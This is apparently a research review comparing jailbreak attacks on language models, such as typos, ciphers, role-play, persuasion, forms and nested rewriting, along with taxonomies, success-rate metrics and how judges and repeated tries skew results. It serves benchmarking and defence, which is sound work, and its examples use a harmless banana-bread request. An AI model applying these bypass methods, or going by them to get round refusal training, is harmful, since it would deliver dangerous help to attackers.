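# Jailbreaking language models by altering characters or by rewording the request: which attacks succeed and why

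## What the attacks change and how success is counted

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, such as one for help with weapons, fraud or abuse. Some methods keep the wording of the request but alter or add characters, using misspellings, random capitals, a cipher, or a string of apparently meaningless characters at the end. Others reword the request or move it into a new setting, such as a role-play or a form with blanks. Researchers have measured both approaches many times, but the success rates are hard to compare because they depend on who judges the answers and how many tries the attacker gets, as well as on the attack.

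Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, hold that neither is a subset of the other. Getting a customer-support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, even though no safety rule forbids it. A role-play prompt sent to a bare model is a jailbreak, but there are no instructions for it to override. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, instead treat jailbreaks as a special case of injection. Under both definitions, a jailbreak targets the model's learned refusal behavior.

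### Refusal training and tokens

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of writing. At that stage it will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it further, in two steps that *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls instruction tuning and preference optimisation. Instruction tuning shows the model examples of requests with suitable answers. Preference optimisation compares possible answers and shifts the model towards the better ones. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The model has to generalise from the requests in its training to requests that were not in it, and a jailbreak works where that generalisation fails.

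The model also receives text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "bread" usually has its own entry. If two letters are swapped to make "braed", the result almost certainly has no entry, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces, perhaps "bra" and "ed". The model then gets two numbers instead of one, and neither is the number for "bread". It can usually still recover the word, since ordinary writing is full of misspellings.

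Damianakis and Psounis estimate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different texts of fifty tokens. Nobody can try them all, so an attacker either follows a method that has worked before or has a computer search a small part of them.

### One request in five forms

A harmless question, "How do I bake banana bread?", can stand in for the requests in the experiments.

| Form | The same request |
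|---|---|
| Typos (character-level perturbation) | Hwo do I bkae bananna braed? |
| Cipher (encoding attack) | Ipx ep J cblf cbobob csfbe? |
| Plain paraphrase | What is the method for making a loaf with bananas? |
| Story (framing attack) | Write a scene in which a baker shows a new apprentice how to bake banana bread. |
| Form (structured wrapper) | Recipe card. Dish: banana bread. Ingredients: ____ Method: ____ |

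A human reading text with typos still sees the same words in the same order, but the model gets unfamiliar tokens for the misspelled words and ordinary tokens for the rest. Maple and colleagues point out that such edits break up sensitive words, which defeats string-matching software, while the model can still work out the request.

The cipher moves each letter one place along the alphabet. The text looks like nonsense to a person until they decode it and recover the exact original question. The model receives almost entirely different tokens and must decode the text before it can answer. A model that cannot do this will probably reply with something irrelevant, in which case the attack fails even though the model has not refused.

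A plain paraphrase keeps the meaning of the request but may keep few of its words. It uses ordinary tokens, so the model has nothing to decode. Unlike the story, it gives the model no new reason to answer. The story keeps the words "how to bake banana bread" intact, and a reader can see that a detailed enough scene would contain the recipe. But the model's task is now to write fiction, and the surrounding tokens describe a baker and an apprentice. The form goes further and contains no question, though anyone looking at it knows what belongs in the blanks. The model receives the labels and layout of a partly completed document, and filling in the rest produces the recipe.

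Xie and colleagues wrote 440 harmful requests as direct instructions, then changed each one in twenty ways, including misspellings, slang, persuasion, ciphers and translation, to make 8,800 further prompts. Because the underlying request stays the same, a change in how often a model refuses must come from the form of the prompt or from chance.

### Two ways of classifying attacks

MLCommons (2026), a consortium that runs benchmarks for AI systems, argues that organisations using informal collections of prompts each test models against a different set of attacks and then struggle to justify what their tests cover. Its taxonomy sorts single-prompt jailbreaks by what they do to the prompt, regardless of the topic of the request. Maple and colleagues built the taxonomy from literature published between 2015 and 2025 and from practitioners' lists. It has four families, eight categories and seventeen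 mechanisms.

The Perturbation family changes the surface of a request but keeps its meaning. One category covers hand edits to a single prompt, and the other covers changes designed for reuse across many prompts. The reusable changes include optimised strings, which are token sequences found by computer search and added to a request. Encoding Abuse has one category for ciphers and Unicode tricks and another for structured wrappers. Overt Carriers openly try to change the rules, either by telling the model to ignore its instructions or by giving it a role or a ready-made template. Composition & Ordering covers harmful requests surrounded by misleading context, and requests that the model must assemble from fragments.

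The taxonomy classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism alone, so that two people labelling the same prompt should choose the same label. For now, it omits prompts in which no mechanism dominates, and these may be common. Damianakis and Psounis labelled thousands of public prompt injections and found that the attacks usually combined several techniques. This is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the data were injections.

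Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, use two labels where MLCommons uses one. Their system has AI agents turn published jailbreak papers into runnable code, and each attack gets a label for its search strategy and another for its carrier, meaning the way it packages the request. There are four search strategies:

- writing a single prompt and stopping there;
- drawing random variants and keeping one that works;
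- adapting from one try to the next without looking at the target model's replies;
- refining the prompt in response to those replies.

The thirty attacks in the collection fall into five classes by carrier. Eleven use contextual wrappers such as stories and roles, eleven use obfuscation that the model must undo, three use linguistic reframing, three use formal wrappers such as code or equations, and two mix several carriers.

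| What changes | MLCommons family | Jailbreak Foundry carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and random noise | Perturbation | Obfuscation |
| Plain paraphrase | Perturbation | Linguistic reframing |
| Ciphers and encodings | Encoding Abuse | Obfuscation |
| Code, forms, fixed formats | Encoding Abuse | Formal wrapper |
| A role or persona | Overt Carriers | Contextual wrapper |
| A scenario around the request | Composition & Ordering | Contextual wrapper |

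The two schemes differ on almost every boundary that matters for comparing altered characters with rewording. Maple and colleagues group typos with paraphrases because both preserve the meaning. Fang and colleagues separate them and place noise with the ciphers. Forms are grouped with ciphers in one scheme but have their own class in the other. Linguistic reframing is also broader than plain paraphrase, since it includes changes of tense and claims of curiosity that alter the apparent purpose of a question.

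Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran the first full benchmark on the taxonomy, with twelve attacks that cover at least one mechanism in each category. They do not disclose which attacks they used, so that developers cannot train against the test. The category of hand-made perturbations includes both character edits and local paraphrases, so readers cannot tell whether its score reflects one or both.

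### Access, baseline and success rate

A black-box attacker can only send prompts to the target model and read its replies. A white-box attacker can also read the model's internal numbers. These include the logits, which are the scores the model gives to each possible next token, and the gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would make a particular output more or less likely. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading it. The distinction is mostly about how the attacker finds a prompt, since an attacker can optimise a string on a downloaded model and then paste it into a commercial chatbot. However, Maple and colleagues caution in their benchmark report that an attack tuned to one model does not always work on others.

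A single-turn attack consists of one prompt and one reply. The MLCommons benchmark tests only single-turn attacks. Five of the thirty attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced run over several turns, so they can use the earlier turns to lead up to the request.

Some models answer some harmful requests without any attack. The baseline is the rate of harmful answers when the tester puts the same requests plainly, as what MLCommons calls a naïve, non-adversarial user would. An attack that gets harmful answers 20% of the time has achieved nothing if the model's baseline is also 20%. In the MLCommons benchmark, the average rate across eight models was 11.08% at baseline and 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls the difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap. It kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two of twelve models in a screening round, and among these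 it favoured the ones that most models handled safely. This selection affects the baseline, so 11.08% is not an estimate of how often models answer harmful requests in general.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, or the share of responses that are harmful, according to a judge. The judge may be a person, a program or another language model, and judges often disagree. Xie and colleagues tell their judge to assess content rather than tone, so a response counts as fulfilling the request if it gives substantial help after an opening apology, and as a refusal if it says a cheerful "sure" but gives nothing useful.

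Whether a paper counts requests or responses can change the figure a great deal. Maple and colleagues count responses in the benchmark:

ASR per response = harmful responses under attack / all responses evaluated under attack

*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) measures success as the percentage of prompts that receive a jailbreak label. With one try per request, this equals the percentage of requests that succeed. The two rates can differ when the attacker has an attempt budget, meaning a number of tries allowed on each request, and a request counts as a success if any try works.

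Suppose a tester has 100 requests, tries each one ten times, and gets 50 harmful responses out of 1,000. The ASR per response is 5%. The ASR per request is also 5% if all 50 came from the same five requests, but 50% if they came from 50 different requests. If a paper reports only one of these figures, readers can't work out the other.

### Repeated tries

When tries are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success follows in two steps. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is

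1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works once in a hundred tries (p = 0.01) has a little under a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in K = 10 tries. With K = 90 the chance is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%, and with K = 300 it is 95%. An attack that looks negligible on one try can therefore look strong in a paper that allows many. If its 60% is compared with another attack's single-try rate, the result reflects the difference in the number of tries as much as the difference between the attacks.

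Real tries rarely meet the formula's conditions. If a model always picks its most probable next token, the same prompt gets the same reply, so repeating it unchanged gains nothing. Requests also differ in difficulty. If half of them have a 2% chance per try and the other half have no chance, the average is still 1%, but the expected ASR per request after 90 tries is about 42%, because half the requests can never succeed. Whenever requests vary in difficulty, putting the average p into the formula overstates what independent repetition achieves. Attacks that use the target model's replies to improve the next prompt can do better than the formula predicts, since a later try may have a higher chance than the first.

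## Side-by-side tests of the two kinds of attack

In 2026, five groups of researchers each compared several kinds of attack using the same models, requests and judge. Differences between attacks within a study therefore can't be due to a more lenient judge or easier requests, though some attacks may have had more tries. Attacks that give a request a new setting or a justification mostly did better than attacks that only alter its characters. But changing the wording alone often achieves little, and familiar role-play templates have almost stopped working on some commercial models.

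### How much each attack adds to the baseline

Maple and colleagues sent 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then in attack form. Each prompt got one reply, and a group of language models judged the replies. These judges wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe replies in a human-labelled set, so the absolute rates are rough.

Responses were harmful in 35.7% of cases for role-play and template attacks and 32.8% for structured wrappers, about 25 and 22 percentage points above the 11.08% baseline. The rates for encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules, and both perturbation categories were between 12.0% and 14.9%, about one to four points above the baseline.

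These rates are for tuned attacks. Before the test, MLCommons tried the documented variants of each attack on about fifteen other requests and three models, and kept the variant that worked best. Each rate also comes from few attacks. MLCommons dropped one of its twelve attacks, the only one that surrounded requests with misleading context, because of a problem with the judge. That left eleven attacks in seven categories, so at least three categories contain only one attack.

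The low scores for perturbation do not measure the effect of altered characters alone, because the hand-made category includes local paraphrases and the reusable category includes paraphrases meant to work on many prompts. Damianakis and Psounis, who compared the MLCommons taxonomy with their own, list these reusable paraphrases alongside adversarial triggers, which are strings meant for the same purpose.

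Direct commands, which alter no characters, scored about as low as encodings. In this benchmark, then, prompts that supply a role, a template or a format scored higher than prompts that present the bare request in some other form. Maple and colleagues interpret the pattern similarly, and add that the low score for encodings may partly reflect models' failure to decode the prompt.

The effect of the attacks also varied with model size. The three smaller models gave harmful answers about 21 points more often under attack than at baseline. The average increase across all eight models was 7.57 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly no change. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer harmful answers under attack. A model's overall rate can stay the same if role-play raises it while failed ciphers lower it. But MLCommons withholds each model's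 rates by attack category, so readers cannot check whether role-play worked better than the other categories on the larger models.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for individual models. The audit uses the twenty SORRY-Bench rewordings, with one reply to each prompt. It covers seventeen systems, made up of nine different models plus four sizes of Qwen3, each size tested with its reasoning mode on and off. A version of Mistral 7B trained for the benchmark judged whether each reply fulfilled the request. The table gives the percentage of replies that did, for eight of the systems.

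| Model | Baseline | Writing style | Persuasion | Cipher | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 45.1 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 47.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.1 | 24.1 | 82.8 | 1.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2 | 34.2 | 88.4 | 2.5 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6 | 39.0 | 88.0 | 1.8 | 41.3 |
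| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 58.6 | 61.9 | 97.1 | 0.9 | 32.6 |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 83.0 | 87.7 | 97.1 | 6.9 | 25.9 |

Misspellings and slang must belong to the writing family, since neither fits the other three. On the three commercial models, this family stayed within 2.5 points of the baseline. That difference is too small to interpret, because Latif and colleagues warn that the baseline runs may have used different settings. Persuasion added about 25 points on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Sonnet 5, and between 54 and 70 on the small Qwen2.5 and Llama models. The most effective style was often misrepresentation, which took Qwen2.5-1.5B from 13.1% to 91.5%. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 it was an appeal to logic, at 57.6% and 58.5%.

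GPT-5.5 is an exception to the pattern. Persuasion did not change its rate, and slang produced the highest rate of any style, at 26.1%. The model returned an empty reply to 54 of the 440 plain requests, and its provider blocked another 37. Some of its apparent resistance may come from a filter or a length limit rather than refusal training.

The cipher scores fall well below the baseline on every model in the table. Latif and colleagues decode every reply to an enciphered prompt before they judge it, so a harmful reply in ordinary English turns into nonsense and counts as a failed attack. The translation scores have a milder problem, because a program translates the replies back into English and reads only the first 3,000 characters.

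### Random noise against nested rewriting

Unlike these two studies, *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate score for random character noise and compares it with twelve other attacks. The study tested ten models released between 2023 and 2025, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful tasks. GPT-4o scored the replies, a second model checked them, and people settled the disagreements.

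In the table below, the average ASR is the share of requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over the ten models. The transfer ASR comes from prompts written against one model and reused on another. The last column gives the average number of tokens an attack used per request on Llama 3 8B, counting prompts and replies.

| What the attack does | Average ASR (%) | Transfer ASR (%) | Tokens per request |
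|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the request and nests it in another task | 66.6 | 32.3 | 5,682 |
| Leads up to the request over several turns | 61.4 | 30.6 | 81,789 |
| Combines a template with an optimised string | 57.7 | 43.4 | 444,005 |
| Turns the request into a code-completion task | 54.6 | 18.0 | 889 |
| Varies ready-made jailbreak templates | 52.2 | 7.8 | 15,959 |
| Rewrites the prompt after each refusal | 50.2 | 28.4 | 74,162 |
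| Adds persuasion | 48.6 | 35.8 | 13,790 |
| Reverses the text | 41.5 | 22.9 | 2,406 |
| Draws on a library of learned strategies | 40.2 | 30.0 | 57,205 |
| Translates the request | 29.7 | 19.2 | 1,827 |
| Puts the request into a cipher | 27.4 | 3.7 | 3,890 |
| Splits the request into parts | 25.6 | 11.4 | 13,734 |
| Adds random character noise | 18.1 | 4.1 | 28,781 |

Nested rewriting ranked first and noise last. Nested rewriting both rewords the request and gives the model an apparently harmless task, such as writing code, so its lead over noise does not show how well rewording works by itself.

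The gap was especially wide on the two models that resisted best overall. On o1-mini, noise worked on 3.5% of requests and nested rewriting on 68.5%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 4.5% and 79.5%.

Other attacks on the surface of the text did much better than noise. Reversed text beat persuasion on three of the ten models: DeepSeek-V3 (80.5% against 63.5%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (26.5% against 15.0%) and Qwen3-235B (73.5% against 66.0%). The attack that combines a template with an optimised string got harmful answers to between 91% and 99% of requests on six models, but to 5% or fewer on the other four. Its success can be credited only partly to altered characters, because it also uses a template.

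On one model, Qwen2.5-Max, noise beat nested rewriting, with success rates of 26.5% and 0%. This reversed when Xu and colleagues repeated the test on nine of the models with a new set of requests that overlapped little with HarmBench. Noise then reached 12% on Qwen2.5-Max and nested rewriting 66%, and nested rewriting did better on all nine models. The attack with the optimised string also rose from 0% to 74% on Qwen2.5-Max, so the two 0% results probably reflect something peculiar to the first set of requests or to that run.

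One possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-Max had seen HarmBench in training. Xu and colleagues did not test whether it had, but they did fine-tune two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench to see the effect. The success rate of noise fell to 4% on both, while nested rewriting still worked on 62% of requests to Qwen and 70% of requests to Mistral. On the new requests, noise worked on the fine-tuned models 4% and 2% of the time, and nested rewriting worked 70% and 84% of the time. Exposure to the benchmark can therefore make noise almost entirely ineffective, but nested rewriting still worked on most requests to these two models, so exposure seems unlikely to explain a success rate of zero.

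Individual figures in these tables may be unreliable. Mistral's rate under noise on HarmBench is 23% in the main table but 46% in the table for the fine-tuning experiment. For Qwen2.5-7B on the new requests, the two published figures are 6% and 52%. Nested rewriting leads in both versions, but the size of its lead on any one model is uncertain.

### Tries, consistency and transfer

Noise depends on repeated tries, so its success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries it was allowed. Xu and colleagues do not state this number. They kept the settings from each attack's original paper, except that they capped the length of multi-turn conversations. The token counts give a rough limit: if each try took at least 100 tokens, noise's 28,781 tokens allowed fewer than 300 tries per request. Nested rewriting used about a fifth as many tokens and got harmful answers to 66% of requests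 on Llama 3 8B, against 11% for noise, so a larger token budget cannot explain the difference. The test does not show how noise would do with thousands of tries.

Nested rewriting might have done better still with more tries. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues used each attack to write ten prompts for each of twelve questions. With nested rewriting, some prompts worked and others failed on every question, so an attacker who tried all ten would have succeeded at least once on all twelve questions. With noise, the prompts had mixed results on only five questions.

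To measure transfer, the researchers wrote prompts against four models and reused them on three others. On the new models, nested rewriting succeeded in 32.3% of cases and noise in 4.1%. Noise did worse because it had succeeded less often on the original models, and both attacks lost about the same proportion of their success when transferred. The transfer ratio, which divides the success rate on the new model by the rate on the original one, averaged 0.43 for nested rewriting and 0.42 for noise. It was much higher for persuasion, at 0.90, and lower for the cipher, at 0.14.

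### Forms, stories and simple rewording

Fang and colleagues offer the best comparison between kinds of rewording. They ran their thirty reproduced attacks on ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The requests came from AdvBench, an older public set of harmful instructions, and GPT-4o judged every reply. On average, formal wrappers such as code succeeded on 66.0% of requests, contextual wrappers such as stories on 60.1%, and linguistic reframing on 39.3%.

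Reframing was the weakest of the five classes, so obfuscation must lie between 39.3% and 60.1%. In this collection, disguising a request therefore worked better on average than rephrasing it. This does not contradict the poor results for noise, because none of the thirty attacks uses random noise. The obfuscation class uses devices such as word puzzles, hidden keywords and reversed text. The collection also leaves out attacks that need white-box access, including strings optimised with gradients.

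The way Fang and colleagues chose the attacks inflates all these averages. They reproduced only published attacks from papers that reported results on AdvBench or on one other benchmark. Someone who invents an attack that works on 5% of requests will probably not publish it. Twenty-five of the thirty attacks had a reported success rate of at least 70%, and the lowest reported rate was 41.6%. The averages therefore describe the successful attacks in each class. They cannot be used to estimate how often a newly written story or form would work, or to determine whether one class produces more failures than another.

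Another problem is that the comparison includes only three formal wrappers and three linguistic reframing attacks, and the quality of the reproductions differed between the two classes. Fang and colleagues first ran each attack under the conditions of its original paper and compared the results with those reported. All three formal wrappers did better than reported, by an average of 5 points. All three reframing attacks did worse, by an average of 8 points, mostly because one fell 16 points short. If the same differences carried over to the ten-model test, they would account for as much as half of the 27-point gap between the two classes.

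The attacks also kept the parameters from their original papers, so the classes were not allowed the same number of attempts. And the averages combine models with very different success rates. Formal wrappers succeeded on 65.2% of requests to GPT-5.1 but 2.1% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company.

### Fixed templates against prompts written for the request

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that a role or a story is not enough to defeat refusal training on recent Anthropic models, though the MLCommons and Jailbreak Foundry results could suggest otherwise. The study put 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later to Fable 5.1. An open-weight model without safety training wrote the attack prompts. Five judge models from five companies then examined each apparent success,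 which counted only if at least four called the answer harmful.

One family of attacks applied six fixed templates to every request. They included an encoding, character ciphers and a way of splitting the request, but also a well-known role-play and a request for an encyclopedia article. A second family reworded each request once with a persuasive argument. The other two families were adaptive, meaning that an attacker model read the target's replies and revised its prompts, following a single line of revisions in one family and several branches at once in the other.

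| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive, one line of revision | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Adaptive, several branches | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The first row pools all six templates, but it contains too few successes for the role-play to have done well. Even if the role-play produced all 80 successes in the 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8, it would have worked on only 1.0% of requests. The same calculation for Fable 5 gives 0.2%. Persuasion did better on both models with a single prompt per request, so its lead over the templates does not depend on extra tries.

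This is far from the 35.7% that role-play and templates reached in the MLCommons benchmark. The two tests used different models, and MLCommons picked the best-performing variant of each attack in advance. The templates in Franco's study were also old and public, which gave developers time to train against them. A persuasive argument written for one request is harder to anticipate because its wording changes every time.

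For the adaptive rates, Franco counts a whole search as one attempt, even though it can send many prompts, whereas each template or persuasive rewording is a single prompt. The extra prompts may have mattered less than one would expect from their number, because most successful searches needed only one or two rounds of revision. The single-line search against Fable 5 covered only about half of the subcategories of harm, so its 4.70% is not quite comparable with the rest of the table.

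Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from answering fewer prompts. In the branching search, it answered 56.1%, while Opus 4.8 answered 91.0%. Among answered prompts, the search succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Persuasion success rates still differed among answered prompts, at 0.7% for Fable 5, 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the easiest to persuade, but Franco used a stronger attacker model against it, which may explain some of the difference.

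### The results in their own units

Two of the five studies tested Opus 4.8, and their results show why the studies' success rates should not be compared directly. Persuasion succeeded 47.9% of the time in the audit by Latif and colleagues and 3.00% of the time in Franco's. The two studies used different requests, persuasive prompts and judges. When Latif and colleagues tested plain requests, the benchmark's own judge counted 23.2% of Opus 4.8's replies as fulfilling the request, while a Claude model judged 5.5% to be unsafe.

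The table gives Opus 4.8's results for both of those studies and averages across models for the others, so readers can compare figures along a row but not down a column.

| Study | What the rate counts | Judge | Baseline | Altered or encoded text | New wording or setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | Harmful responses, one per prompt | Several language models | 11.08% | Encodings and perturbations 12.0–14.9% (perturbations may include paraphrase) | Role-play and templates 35.7%; wrappers 32.8% |
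| Xu and colleagues | Requests answered harmfully; tries differ by attack | GPT-4o, a second model and people | Not in the comparison | Noise 18.1%; cipher 27.4%; reversed text 41.5% | Persuasion 48.6%; code 54.6%; nested rewriting 66.6% |
| Fang and colleagues | Requests answered harmfully; tries differ by attack | GPT-4o | Not in the comparison | Obfuscation between 39.3% and 60.1%; no random noise | Reframing 39.3%; contextual wrappers 60.1%; formal wrappers 66.0% |
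| Latif and colleagues, Opus 4.8 | Responses that fulfil the request, one per prompt | Mistral 7B, trained for the benchmark | 23.2% | Ciphers 0.8% | Writing style, including misspellings, 23.6%; persuasion 47.9% |
| Franco, Opus 4.8 | Successful attempts; a whole search counts as one | Four of five language models must agree | Not in the comparison | Fixed templates 0.17% (encodings and role-play together) | Persuasion 3.00%; adaptive search 7.66–8.52% |

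## How judging and the number of attempts change the ranking

Each side-by-side test ranked its attacks with a single judging method, so a different judge might have produced a different order. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by scoring the same eight attacks in three ways. They put fifty harmful requests from AdvBench to three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B.

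The simplest judge, keyword matching, searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. The second is a classifier trained on pairs of answers in which people chose the more helpful and harmless one. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which scores refusals as zero and rates other answers by how specific and convincing they are. The table shows success rates as percentages of 150 cases (fifty requests on each of three models).

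| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a low-resource language | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting by the target model itself | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Optimised string | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Prompts evolved by genetic search | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
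| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Harmful example answers before the request | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| Plain request (baseline) | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranks first with two of the judges and last among the attacks with the third. The attack translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages with little training text, and then translates the answers into English. Nguyen and colleagues read one selected answer from Vicuna for each of the fifty requests and found that 31 only translated the request back. An equivalent would be asking in Zulu how to bake banana bread and getting the reply "How do you bake banana bread?" Keyword matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal.

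Comparing the optimised string with the fictional scenario directly tests altered text against a new setting. The two attacks tie under keyword matching, the string leads by 21 points under the classifier, and the scenario leads by 11 points under Qwen3-30B. Each attack submitted one final answer per request, so the reversal does not come from one attack having more answers to choose from.

The classifier counted none of the 150 answers to the fictional scenario as successes, while Qwen3-30B counted 56. Without human labels for these answers, nobody can tell which judge was more accurate. Even when Qwen3-30B is the judge, the fictional scenario leads by only 16 cases out of 150, and the team did not repeat the whole experiment to measure how much the results vary. Persuasion's first place calls for similar caution because Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and judged the answers.

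### Empty jailbreaks

Doubts about translation as an attack go back to a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. In an empty jailbreak like this, the model does not refuse but gives the attacker nothing useful.

Their scoring method, StrongREJECT, supplied the instructions that Nguyen and colleagues later gave to Qwen3-30B. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates its specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

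score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, and so a score of 0.5. That narrowly fails the test in the October study, which required more than 0.5.

To check StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers covering seventeen attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored answers 0.48 too high on average, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, keyword matching also tended to rank attacks higher when people rated them lower. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

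Their proposed explanation is that attacks which get past refusals also tend to make the model less capable. They tested this with 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety behavior. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so any difference in answer quality should come from the attack's effect on its abilities. They also applied the attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the attacks that prevented the most refusals on ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers, and unusual encodings seemed especially damaging.

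A judge that checks only for refusal tends to overrate attacks that confuse the model. When Souly and colleagues scored the quality of answers from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B, the two most effective methods both used a language model to reword the request, one by revising it repeatedly and the other by making it persuasive.

### Why the errors differ between attacks

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, compared human verdicts with those of seven automatic judges for five attacks. They used 200 AdvBench requests and four older models: Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Five graduate students judged the answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. An answer counted as a success only if it gave detailed, workable guidance. The table averages the success rates over the four models.

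| Attack | People (%) | Keyword matching (%) | GPT-4 (%) | StrongREJECT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested rewriting | 17.5 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 30.0 |
| Repeated revision, separate lines | 12.0 | 60.0 | 31.5 | 25.4 |
| Repeated revision, branching | 11.6 | 63.0 | 30.4 | 25.0 |
| Fictional scenario | 8.8 | 52.4 | 27.1 | 18.3 |
| Code and encryption | 5.8 | 90.9 | 37.6 | 6.8 |

Human judges put the fictional scenario three points ahead of code and encryption. GPT-4 put code and encryption ahead by about ten points, and keyword matching put them ahead by 38. StrongREJECT agreed with the human order but showed a larger gap. Some of the figures look doubtful, since six of the seven automatic judges have identical rates for one of the revision attacks on Vicuna and GPT-4o-mini, but this does not affect the comparison between fiction and encryption.

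Nested rewriting ranked first in the test by Xu and colleagues, and it also ranks first here when people judge the answers. But when GPT-4 judged them, it overestimated the attack's success by 49 points, compared with 18 for the fictional scenario. In the earlier test, people reviewed only the answers on which two model judges disagreed, so they would not have seen an answer that both models misjudged. The attack's lead may be real but much smaller than the published figures suggest.

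When a model fails to decode an encrypted request, its answer is irrelevant but contains no refusal and may include code or alarming words from the prompt, so a judge can mistake it for a success. The opposite error happens when the model answers in cipher, because a real success looks like nonsense to the judge unless the tester decodes it correctly.

Stories can also be misjudged. A character can plan a crime without the text explaining how to commit it, but a judge that checks for harmful themes may still count the scene as a success. A judge used to ordinary instructions could also miss usable details in dialogue. Liu and colleagues found that role-play text and code snippets often misled OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged at most 6% of answers for any combination of attack and model.

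Rewriting a request can also change its meaning. In one example from Liu and colleagues, nested rewriting turned a request about stealing sensitive information into one about ordinary theft. The answer was still harmful, so a judge that ignored the original request would count the attack as a success. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, call this semantic drift. They found that several attacks that restate or repeatedly revise a request did much worse under their stricter judge than in the original papers.

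Judging errors do not consistently favour either altered text or rewording. Keyword matching greatly overstates the success of encryption and translation, while a judge that looks for harmful content can overstate the success of nested rewriting even more.

### How well the judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers. One set has 400 answers to five attacks, including optimised strings, repeated revision and role-play templates. The other has 330 answers, none of them refusals, to eight attacks, including fiction, code and changes of tense. Five of the methods need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five.

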